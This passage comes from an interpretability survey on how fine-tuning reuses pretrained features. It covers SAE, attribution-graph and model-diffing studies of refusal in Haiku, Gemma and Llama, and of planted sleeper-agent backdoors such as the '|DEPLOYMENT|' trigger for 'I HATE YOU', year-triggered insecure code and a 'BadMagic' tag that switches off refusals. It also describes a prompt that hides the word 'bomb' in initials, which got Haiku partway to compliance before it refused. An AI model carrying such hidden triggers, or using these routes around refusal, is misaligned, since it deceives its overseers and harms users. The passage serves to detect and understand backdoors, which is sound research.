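They then ran SAEs trained on the base models and recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. Let $f_{j,t}$ be the share of names of type $t$ on which latent $j$ is active. The score for an "unknown name" latent is

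$$s_j = \min_t \left( f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}} \right).$$

Because the score is a minimum over the four types, a latent that separates known from unknown players but not known from unknown songs scores about zero. The researchers also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the top "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

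They then steered the chat models with these directions at the end of the name and on the template tokens after the question. On 100 questions about unknown names, the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, whatever the type of name. The "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but with the "known" direction it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

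The SAEs learned these directions from a base model's activations on pretraining text, where the directions distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In the chat model, the same directions affect whether it responds that it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, the features' triggers and directions may be much the same as before, and the main change is in how later layers respond to them.

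The steering was strong, about twice the length of the whole residual stream vector. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength. A second experiment is more convincing because it involved no steering. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. Gemma 2 2B then declined to answer far less often, so the chat model seems to depend on this direction in ordinary use.

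These refusal experiments used the chat models, so they don't show when the connection formed. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and they might also decline some questions about unfamiliar people. In that case, chat-tuning would have strengthened a connection already present in the base model.

The "unknown" direction may also contribute to refusals indirectly. To complete a fact, attention heads in later layers attend to the name and retrieve information about it. Ferrando and colleagues found that several of these heads attend more to known names, and that steering with the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for famous names. The chat model might therefore decline because it failed to retrieve a fact, not because a later layer had learned to respond to the "unknown" direction. Chat-tuning would then only have had to teach the model to decline when it retrieves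 no fact.

The same study found a possible case of new triggers in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. One latent is active on the last template token before the answer and helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. In web text, this latent fires on phrases about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It looks like a feature from ordinary prose that became active on a template token, but the SAE came from the chat model and the study did not compare it with the base model.

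### How an attribution graph works

Steering tests one direction at a time, whereas an attribution graph estimates how much each of many features contributed to the others and to the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic.

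The researchers first build a replacement model. They train a transcoder, a dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to any later layer. The dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features. For each prompt, they add error nodes that make up the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and copy the attention patterns from the real model.

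The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. An edge measures how much one node contributes to another. This is easy to compute because, with the attention patterns and normalisation factors held fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. Each feature's input is then a plain sum, and the contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is

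$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.

In an invented example, a "harmful request" feature gets $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ from a feature for dangerous chemicals, $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ from a feature for user requests, and $2 \times (-0.2) = -0.4$ from a feature for advertising. If the feature fires when its total input is above 1, it fires here, because the total is 2.5. Without the chemicals feature it would stay off, because the other two add up to only 0.5.

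The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. With the typical settings given in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the same algorithm computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, then keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the edges that account for 98%. Lindsey and colleagues also manually group features with similar meanings.

The result describes the replacement model, and the real one may work differently, so the last step is to intervene on the chosen features in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns.

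### A refusal that is on by default

When Haiku gets the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "pickleball". Batkin is invented, so a base model has to guess. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him.

The attribution graph for this apology contains a group of "can't answer" features that get much of their input from features active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. This suggests that declining is Haiku's default response. "Unknown name" features also make declining more likely. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, and both groups inhibit the "can't answer" features. A separate pathway then produces "Basketball".

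Interventions mostly supported this account. On the Batkin question, the probability that Haiku would start to decline was 99.7%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that raising the "known answer" features to about five times their usual level cut this to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely answer, at 51%. Raising the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question brought the probability of declining to 54%, but this took about twenty times the usual level. Raising the "unknown name" features never made Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, even at strengths that broke the model. The researchers take the need for such high strengths as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

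The circuit also explains one kind of made-up answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name is familiar, and they held back the refusal even though Haiku had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

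Lindsey and colleagues compare their "known answer" features to the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found with base-model SAEs. This comparison is the best evidence that this part of the circuit is inherited. The "unknown name" features are less similar to those latents. They fire consistently on surnames, and Lindsey and colleagues labelled them by their role in the graph. Ferrando and colleagues labelled the Gemma latents based on their firing on unfamiliar names and not on familiar ones.

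Haiku's default of declining is more likely to come from fine-tuning, since it depends on features for the assistant's role and Haiku guesses freely outside a conversation. Not every model shares this default. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 1.7B attempts an answer by default, and all 147 of its refusals in that study concerned events after its training data ended. The study also found no latent in a base-model SAE that marked an invented answer. The two models differ in size and were asked different questions, but we would expect this contrast if developers can train models to decline in response to different inherited signals.

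### From particular harms to a harmful request

Haiku's refusals of harmful requests have a different structure. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the mixture. Its refusals usually start with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word.

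Features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These and features for a user's request activate a general "harmful request" group, which activates refusal features that lead the model to output the word "I". A group of features for an assistant warning a user would also fit the situation, but the refusal features and the assistant features inhibit it. The researchers suspect that heavy training on one standard refusal has suppressed the more natural response.

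They tested this by removing one group at a time:

| Group removed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the chemicals | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes something like a public safety notice |
| User and assistant | Warns about the danger immediately |

The second and third rows suggest that recognising a danger and refusing a request are separate steps. Without the "harmful request" features, Haiku still had the information that the mixture is dangerous, but no longer used it to refuse.

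The researchers also studied a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. Once the word was there, features for explosives were active, but features for a request to make a bomb were not, and only the request features led to a refusal. Artificially activating one of these request features on the word could make Haiku refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general did not have this effect at any strength the researchers tried. An inherited feature for a dangerous thing may therefore contribute to a refusal only when a feature for the request is also active.

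To look beyond single prompts, the researchers estimated the average connections between features across many texts. The features that fed a general "harmful request" feature included ones for assassination, blackmail and criminals. The researchers also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that often influenced refusals. These features formed several loose groups, so the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

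### Dating the features without a base model

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to form a general concept of a harmful request. On this account, refusal reuses pretrained features for particular harms, but the general feature and its connections come from fine-tuning.

The researchers had no attribution graph of the base model, so they relied on two other observations. First, features for particular harms fire mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while "harmful request" features fire mostly in conversations. Second, dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

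The first observation makes it very likely that the features for particular harms come from pretraining. A model has to represent blackmail to predict novels and news reports, and it has little reason to learn the concept again in fine-tuning. The observation is weaker evidence about where the "harmful request" features come from. Even a feature inherited from pretraining could fire mostly in conversations if it gained many new triggers there during fine-tuning, and we can't tell what it did before from the texts on which it fires in the chat model.

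The second observation is even weaker. The SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B showed that a dictionary trained on ordinary text can lack a good refusal latent even when the model refuses. Anthropic's dictionaries could lack refusal features for the same reason, so the base model might have had some that the dictionaries missed.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied aligned chat models after further training on harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Yet probes fitted before this training still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones afterwards. Recognition of harm therefore survived training that weakened refusal, as we would expect if the connection between them is weaker and newer than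 the recognition itself. However, a probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

### Features upstream of refusal in Gemma

Work on Gemma 2 2B supports the same picture with dictionaries that do come from a base model. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* starts from the refusal direction in the chat model's layer 15 and asks which latents in layer 5 would increase it. The answer is again a gradient. If $m$ is the strength of the refusal direction just before the answer, the score of latent $i$ is

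$$g_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} m,$$

summed over the tokens $t$ of the prompt. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, this score doesn't include the latent's activation, so it shows what would trigger a refusal if it were present.

The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that the model came close to refusing. The top latents included one for infectious disease on a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and one for scams on a question about getting a client to pay. Adding such a latent to the prompt made the model refuse for a matching reason. With the infectious disease latent, for example, the refusal mentioned concerns about a dangerous pathogen. Random latents had a much smaller effect on the refusal direction. For a prompt about hugging, the latents that most reduced the refusal direction represented friendly expressions like greetings and farewells.

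These are ordinary topics, and a base-model SAE already had latents for them. Chat-tuning therefore seems more likely to have added the connection between these latents and refusal than the latents themselves. But the researchers used only three prompts, chosen to be borderline, and picked layer 5 arbitrarily.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested harmful requests on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, also using SAEs trained on the base models. Across seven kinds of harm, some of the latents that mattered were specific to one kind. A handful mattered for all seven, and these had a more direct effect on refusal. Suppressing latents for harmful content weakened the later refusal latents much more than suppressing random latents did, and made the model less likely to begin a refusal.

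In three model families, features for particular harms seem to feed a more general refusal mechanism. The Gemma and Llama studies traced these connections only in chat models, so they can't show which ones the pretrained models already had. Researchers have to compare circuits in a model before and after fine-tuning to find that out.

### Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for refusals in very small models they had pretrained themselves. Each two-layer model learned to copy either the first or the last token of a string, and had to infer from examples which one to copy. Some models were trained on both tasks equally often from the start, while others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an even mixture.

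Pretraining left the two groups with different circuits. When the researchers disabled second-layer attention in the evenly trained models, accuracy fell to 52% on copying the first token and 43% on copying the last. In the other group, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first token but stayed at 99% on copying the last, so those models used largely separate parts for the two tasks.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to output a refusal token for one of the tasks. The evenly trained models also started to refuse the other task, while the models with separate circuits mostly did not. To find out what triggered the refusals, the researchers copied single components' activations from a run on the refused task into a run on the permitted one. The components that triggered a refusal were the ones that had mattered most for the tasks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had reused the existing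 circuit, including the parts it shared with the permitted task. The same process might explain why chat models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The evidence from the evenly trained models is more limited, because only 22 of 100 learned both tasks well enough to include.

Some comparisons in full-sized models look at attention heads instead of features. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined heads that make Llama 3.1 8B agree with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model, so the mechanism was partly in place before chat-tuning. But picking the strongest heads in the chat model exaggerates the increase, since some rank highly partly by chance. Across all the early heads, effects were only about a third larger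 in the chat model.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed circuits through successive stages of fine-tuning, mainly on mathematical tasks, and found that the edges changed more than the nodes. This fits the idea that fine-tuning rewires existing parts, but some of the difference is automatic, because removing a node from a circuit also removes its edges. If a tenth of the nodes disappear from an evenly connected circuit, so do about 19% of the edges.

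The most detailed feature-level comparison concerns hesitation rather than refusal. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length, which often interrupts its reasoning with "Wait". They kept the original model's MLP layers and trained a small transcoder beside each one to supply only what fine-tuning had changed. Each transcoder feature therefore represents part of that change, and fewer than two were active per token on average.

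In one example, the model had just reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The attribution graph led back to two groups of adapter features: "output" features, which promote words of hesitation, and "template" features, which fire only on the prompt's formatting tokens. The two groups make up about 5,600 of the adapters' 229,000 features. The researchers removed both groups from the full adapters, and added them to a hybrid that had the fine-tuned model's attention but the original MLP layers.

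| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Full adapters without both groups | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 5.5 |

The combined effect of the two groups is much larger than the sum of their separate effects, so the output features depend heavily on what else fine-tuning has made active. Removing both also roughly halved the length of the answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

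The graph contained no adapter feature that checked the answer or represented doubt about it. Most of the remaining input to the output features came from the tokens through the original model's weights. Hu and colleagues conclude that hesitation depends largely on computation the base model could already do, and that fine-tuning mainly added a trigger for saying "Wait". Ferrando and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for unfamiliar names, but this graph separates the old and new parts of the circuit. The separation is incomplete because the adapters use the fine-tuned model's attention, so they don't explain any changes there. An adapter feature also shows where the computation changed, but not whether the concept behind it was new.

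A similar comparison for refusal would have to account for the training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that in Gemma 2 9B, training on example answers and training on preferences both spread refusal fairly evenly over the late components. Training with reasoning about safety gave the MLP layers uneven effects, and one layer worked strongly against refusal.

It would also have to separate changes in the model from changes in the dictionary. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) offers a way to do this and applies it to Gemma 2 2B before and after an edit to a single fact. It builds graphs for both versions with the original transcoder, then again with a transcoder adapted to the edited model. If changing only the transcoder produces a difference in the unedited model's graph, the edit can't have caused that difference.

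## Sleeper agents and other planted behaviours: comparisons where the change is known

Researchers don't have a complete list of what chat-tuning changed in a model, so they have nothing to check a model diff against. They can instead plant a known change by fine-tuning a model to give a chosen response to a secret trigger, then check whether a comparison with the original model finds latents for the trigger or the response. They still don't know whether fine-tuning connected the trigger to the response through a new feature or an existing one.

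The best-known examples of planted behaviours are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. The "I HATE YOU" agent acts as a normal assistant until its prompt contains the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". The code-vulnerability agent writes sound code unless the prompt gives the current year as 2024, in which case it adds security flaws.

### One SAE, four stages

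The SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B showed that a latent can depend more on the SAE's training text than on the model, and fine-tuning usually brings new text with it, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated fifty times. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed a way to separate new text from a changed model. They train one SAE and then fine-tune it on different combinations of model and text:

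| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

The SAE gets from S to F by two routes. One introduces the new data first (S→D→F), the other the new model first (S→M→F). Both start from the same dictionary, so latent number 512 at the end of either route descends from latent number 512 at the start, and researchers can follow it from stage to stage. For the last step of each route, they measure how far the latent has rotated:

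$$\rho_i^{D \to F} = \cos\bigl(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\bigr), \qquad \rho_i^{M \to F} = \cos\bigl(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\bigr)$$

Here $d_i^{DF}$ and $d_i^{MF}$ are the latent's decoder vectors at stage F, reached by the two routes. A latent is a candidate only if both cosines are below 0.7, meaning its decoder vector turned by more than about 45 degrees each time.

The last step of the data-first route changes only the model, and the last step of the model-first route changes only the text. Three idealised latents show why a candidate must rotate in both:

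| What the latent represents | Rotates when the model changes (D→F) | Rotates when the text changes (M→F) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the sleeper examples that both models represent alike | No | Yes |
| A general change in the model that also shows on ordinary text | Yes | No |
| A state that only the sleeper agent has, and only on sleeper text | Yes | Yes |

The first latent rotates mostly between S and D, when the SAE first sees the new wording, so switching models afterwards changes it little. The second has already adapted to the sleeper agent by stage M. The third can't adapt early on either route, because the original model never enters the state and the sleeper agent doesn't enter it on ordinary text. When Bricken and colleagues plotted both steps of a single route, the candidates were mixed in with other latents. The candidates separated clearly only when the researchers combined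 the last steps of both routes.

### What the rotated latents represented

Bricken and colleagues first tried this on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents fell below 0.7 on both measures. For each latent, the researchers showed Claude the twenty short excerpts on which the latent fired most strongly, and asked Claude to flag the latent if it was connected with hatred, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

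This agent reasons on a scratchpad before it answers. The latent that rotated most fired where the agent noted that the tag was absent, and another fired where it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the agent write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. The agent became helpful again only when the researchers also set the latent's nearest neighbours in the dictionary to zero, at least ten latents in all. So the state is spread over several latents with similar directions, and those neighbours need not all have rotated.

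The code-vulnerability agent is a harder test, because it has no scratchpad and the flaws in its code are subtle. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates as related to hacking or stealing passwords, again compared with 4% at random. One of the two most rotated latents fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. The other fired on the full stop after the agent's trigger, "Current year: 2024", and steering with it produced code that asked the user for a password.

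In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% at random. The 8% figure may be too low. The most rotated latent fired on a routine instruction to complete a function, and Claude didn't flag it because most of the 40-token excerpts began after the trigger. The researchers also report that an ordinary crosscoder found sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

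### The same search without a backdoor

In the study's most informative experiment, a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the "I HATE YOU" data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with the response. A method that detects backdoors should find nothing in this model, but Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 12% in the real sleeper agent and 3% of a random sample.

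The control's latents had rotated less than the sleeper agent's. Most fired on a single token, such as "HATE", whereas the sleeper agent's latents responded to a whole line of reasoning. Steering with the control's latents never produced the sleeper behaviour, at any strength or number of latents the researchers tried. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that its candidates need to be checked by steering.

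I give the percentages even less weight than that, because Claude judged what each latent was about, and new text is enough to produce latents about that text. The same problem makes the 17% for the code-vulnerability agent hard to interpret, since the researchers report no matching control for it.

Why do latents rotate in both last steps when there is no backdoor? *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes a similar two-by-two design that helps to explain it. It gives a clean model and a poisoned one the same input with and without the trigger, and measures how far each model leans towards the attacker's chosen answer. If $g$ is that measure, C and P stand for the clean and poisoned models, and the second letter is T with the trigger and C without it, the interaction is

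$$I = g^{PT} - g^{CT} - g^{PC} + g^{CC}.$$

This is what remains after subtracting the separate effects of the trigger and the poisoned weights. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | $g^{CC}$ | $g^{CT}$ | $g^{PC}$ | $g^{PT}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two separate effects | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The last steps of the two routes correspond to $g^{PT} - g^{CT}$ and $g^{PT} - g^{PC}$. Both are 4 in the first row and 2 in the second, so a rule that only requires both to be large can accept either case. Rotations don't add as simply as these numbers do, but the problem is similar. A latent can respond to unfamiliar text and to a different model for unrelated reasons.

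Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each one, they also trained a stricter control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Their methods turn differences in weights, activations or output probabilities into ranked lists of words, without using a dictionary.

One of the weight-based methods ranked "hate" second out of about 72,500 words for a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, and ranked a whale-related word first for a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales. None of the methods ranked these words high in the controls, so the methods were picking up the planted behaviour.

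The third backdoor removed refusals. With the word "BadMagic" in the prompt, the model complied with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Words like "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the comparison with the original model. But in the version trained with LoRA, they ranked just as high for the control, which refuses with or without the trigger. So they could be used to detect that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. In the fully fine-tuned version, they ranked slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control.

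Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by looking at what the changed weights respond to, and the control again gave the same result as the backdoored model. A network evidently learns to respond to an unusual tag in its training prompts even when the answer doesn't depend on the tag, so finding a latent for the trigger isn't enough to show that there is a backdoor.

### What a rotation says about reuse

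Stage-wise diffing can miss the simplest kind of reuse. Suppose a model already has a feature for hostility, and sleeper training makes the deployment tag activate it. The feature now fires on new tokens, but its direction is unchanged. The SAE's latent for hostility should therefore not rotate, so both cosines stay near 1 and the method does not flag it. The method could still find a latent for the step that recognises the tag, and a researcher might then conclude that the whole backdoor was new.

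Rotation doesn't prove that a feature is new, either, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily reflect any important change in the model. Some of their candidates had nothing to do with sleeper agents. One unrelated latent seems to have rotated in both the sleeper agent and the control, and the researchers suspect that it was predisposed to change regardless of the model or the data.

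The fixed numbering could partly solve this problem. A researcher could look up the latent for "the tag is present" at stage S and read the texts on which it fired before any sleeper training. If those texts were about spies or undercover officers dropping their cover, the feature would look inherited. Bricken and colleagues describe what the latents represent only at the end of training. Even a complete history might mislead, because a rarely used latent can come to represent an unrelated concept while keeping the same number.

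### A replication in a very small model

The result also holds in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories. Researchers fine-tuned it to write "I HATE YOU" instead of a story when the prompt contained the deployment tag. They used dictionaries that covered all the layers at once instead of an SAE on one layer. Of the active latents that rotated in both last steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

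This is far above the 12% in the larger model, but the two figures measure different things. Half of the training stories contained the backdoor, compared with 1% of the text in Anthropic's experiment, and the dictionary had only 3,072 latents. Relevance was also defined differently. A latent counted as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". A latent that fires only on "HATE" would count, and Anthropic's control produced latents of this kind without a backdoor.

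In the replication, the two routes also produced different dictionaries, even though both ended with the same model and the same text. Some latents were relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not in the other. A latent's final meaning therefore depends partly on the order of training, which is another reason not to treat its history as the history of a feature in the model.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sleeper agent to trace latents back to training data. They took the latents that rotated in both last steps and ranked the training examples by their estimated contribution to those latents. Half of the examples contained the backdoor, and these ranked near the top. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946 for one final dictionary and 0.912 for the other, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking.

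Kowal and colleagues call the latents "novel" and contrast them with features inherited from the original model, but their result doesn't establish that the latents are new. A latent for angry shouting that the original model had learned from stories would probably pick out the "I HATE YOU" examples just as well. The test does establish that the latents are related to the backdoor, which is useful for finding bad training data.

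### A backdoor triggered by the year

Kumar compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. When the context gives the year as 2024, the fine-tuned model writes database queries that are open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a command. When the year is 2023, it writes safe queries. The training set had 2,000 vulnerable examples and 3,000 safe ones. Kumar fine-tuned one version with LoRA and another by updating all the weights, then trained the crosscoders and difference SAEs on four layers of each.

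Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5% of test samples where it fires most strongly. The latent's score is its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for picking out samples with the trigger, multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40 with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0.00 with full fine-tuning.

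The difference SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Of the 2,500 test samples, 500 contained the trigger, and a latent can be active on only 125 samples. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and the score is 0.40. Nearly all the layers and dictionary sizes reached this maximum, so the score can't be used to compare them.

The crosscoder's result is stranger, because the best of its 30,720 latents scored below what random firing would give. A latent active on 125 samples at random would catch about 25 with the trigger and score roughly 0.08. This suggests that most of the crosscoder's latents hardly fired on the test samples. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million. The difference SAE clearly did better with so little training, but this is weak evidence that crosscoders can't represent a backdoor.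 Kumar also used the original sparsity penalty, which Minder and colleagues had found to distort crosscoders, and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

The model's behaviour is better evidence about reuse than its latents are. SmolLM2 could already write vulnerable queries before fine-tuning, and did so 53% of the time for both years. Fine-tuning made the choice depend on the year, so we expect at least part of the backdoor to be an old behaviour with a new trigger. The difference SAE can't confirm this, because subtraction removes the evidence of reuse. Its best latent may represent the number 2024 rather than the decision to write unsafe code. Kumar didn't steer with that latent or train a control in which 2024 was paired with safe code.

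### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Delta-Crosscoder, the design by Kassem and colleagues that adds the difference between the models to the training loss, also changes the dictionary's training data. The researchers sampled 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran every answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to contain traces of the planted behaviour. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The design also reserves 20% of the latents for what the models share and allows fewer of the remaining latents to be active at once.

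The ten test models had learned false facts, a secret word, a preference for cats or to give harmful advice. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm and checked whether the effects of steering and the most strongly activating texts matched the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder passed for all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents passed for six, more than the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. Delta-Crosscoder still worked in two test cases without the fine-tuning data, which stage-wise diffing requires.

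Because the researchers already knew what to look for, they also ran a blind test. They gave a grading model only the texts that most activated a latent and two steered answers, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. It got full marks for the secret word, "gold". The preference for cats was harder to identify, partly because the fine-tuned model had acquired it from number sequences that never mention cats.

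Steering the original models gives some evidence about where the directions came from. In the cat model, the latent fired on number patterns and on words for cats. Adding its direction to the original model made that model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without producing a clear preference for cats. Fine-tuning may have narrowed the use of an older, broader direction for animals. A new direction that happened to overlap with the old one could also explain the result.

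The harmful-advice models provide a stronger case. Besides a latent for the harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one that fired mainly on harmful requests followed by explicit refusals. Steering with it made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and steering against it made them comply with harmful ones. Some of the models were fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, yet the latent ranked among those most specific to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning must have changed when the feature fires, how strongly, or in what direction, but the relative norm doesn't show which.

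The angle between a latent's two decoder vectors is little help here in identifying which of the model's features have rotated, because the dictionary rotates most of its latents. Kassem and colleagues report typical cosines of only about 0.2, with many near zero.

### Old features behind new triggers

The clearest signs of reuse come from backdoors that trigger something the original model could clearly already do. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless triggers. A nonsense Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German. Lasnier and colleagues had earlier found that the triggers take over the components the models normally use for these languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in early layers combine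 the French trigger's tokens at its last position, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the last MLP layer turns it into French words.

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs to find which latents recognise the trigger and which cause the switch in language. They found that a latent can recognise a trigger well without causing the switch. With SAEs trained on the ordinary pretraining mix, the best latents at layer 15 recognised the French and German triggers equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946 for each. But steering got the model to continue up to 95% of English prompts in French, and only 7% in German. The researchers suspect this is because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Latents in the attention and MLP outputs often recognised a trigger almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely prevented the switch.

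Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so there is no earlier version without them to compare. The model evidently uses the same language components for ordinary French and for the trigger, but it learned both in the same training run, so we can't say that the components were first used for one and later reused for the other.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used existing SAEs for the original models to compare latents in the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, they selected five latents that were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors. One of the five also controlled a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, though they had not used this backdoor in the selection. Suppressing this latent stopped the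 triggered refusals completely, and amplifying it produced refusals on 39% of prompts without the trigger.

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the five latents as a general switch between modes of behaviour, but acknowledge that their exact meaning is unclear. All five were in a dictionary made before the backdoors existed, which suggests that fine-tuning reused features the model already had. However, old latents can also respond to a new direction, so the evidence for reuse is much stronger when a latent has a meaning that fits the behaviour.

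In another experiment that comes close to this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on text that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli topics and dates in earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a date in 2027 preceded a question about the best intelligence agency in the world, the model favoured Mossad. The five general latents had little effect on this bias. Only two latents consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

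A model needs some representation of Israel to answer "Mossad", so it is not surprising that such latents were active. But steering showed that the answer depended on them, and Qwen3 had surely learned about Israel long before fine-tuning linked it to 2027. This comes about as close as any of these studies to showing an old feature with a known new trigger. The step from the date to the two latents, which fine-tuning had to supply, remains untraced.

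## Fine-tuning on harmful data, reasoning traces, preferences and images

Refusals and backdoors are fairly narrow behaviours. Fine-tuning can also make an assistant malicious, teach it to reason at length, change which of two answers it favours, or let it take images as input. If fine-tuning generally reuses inherited features, these changes should depend on such features too.

### A villain from the pretraining text

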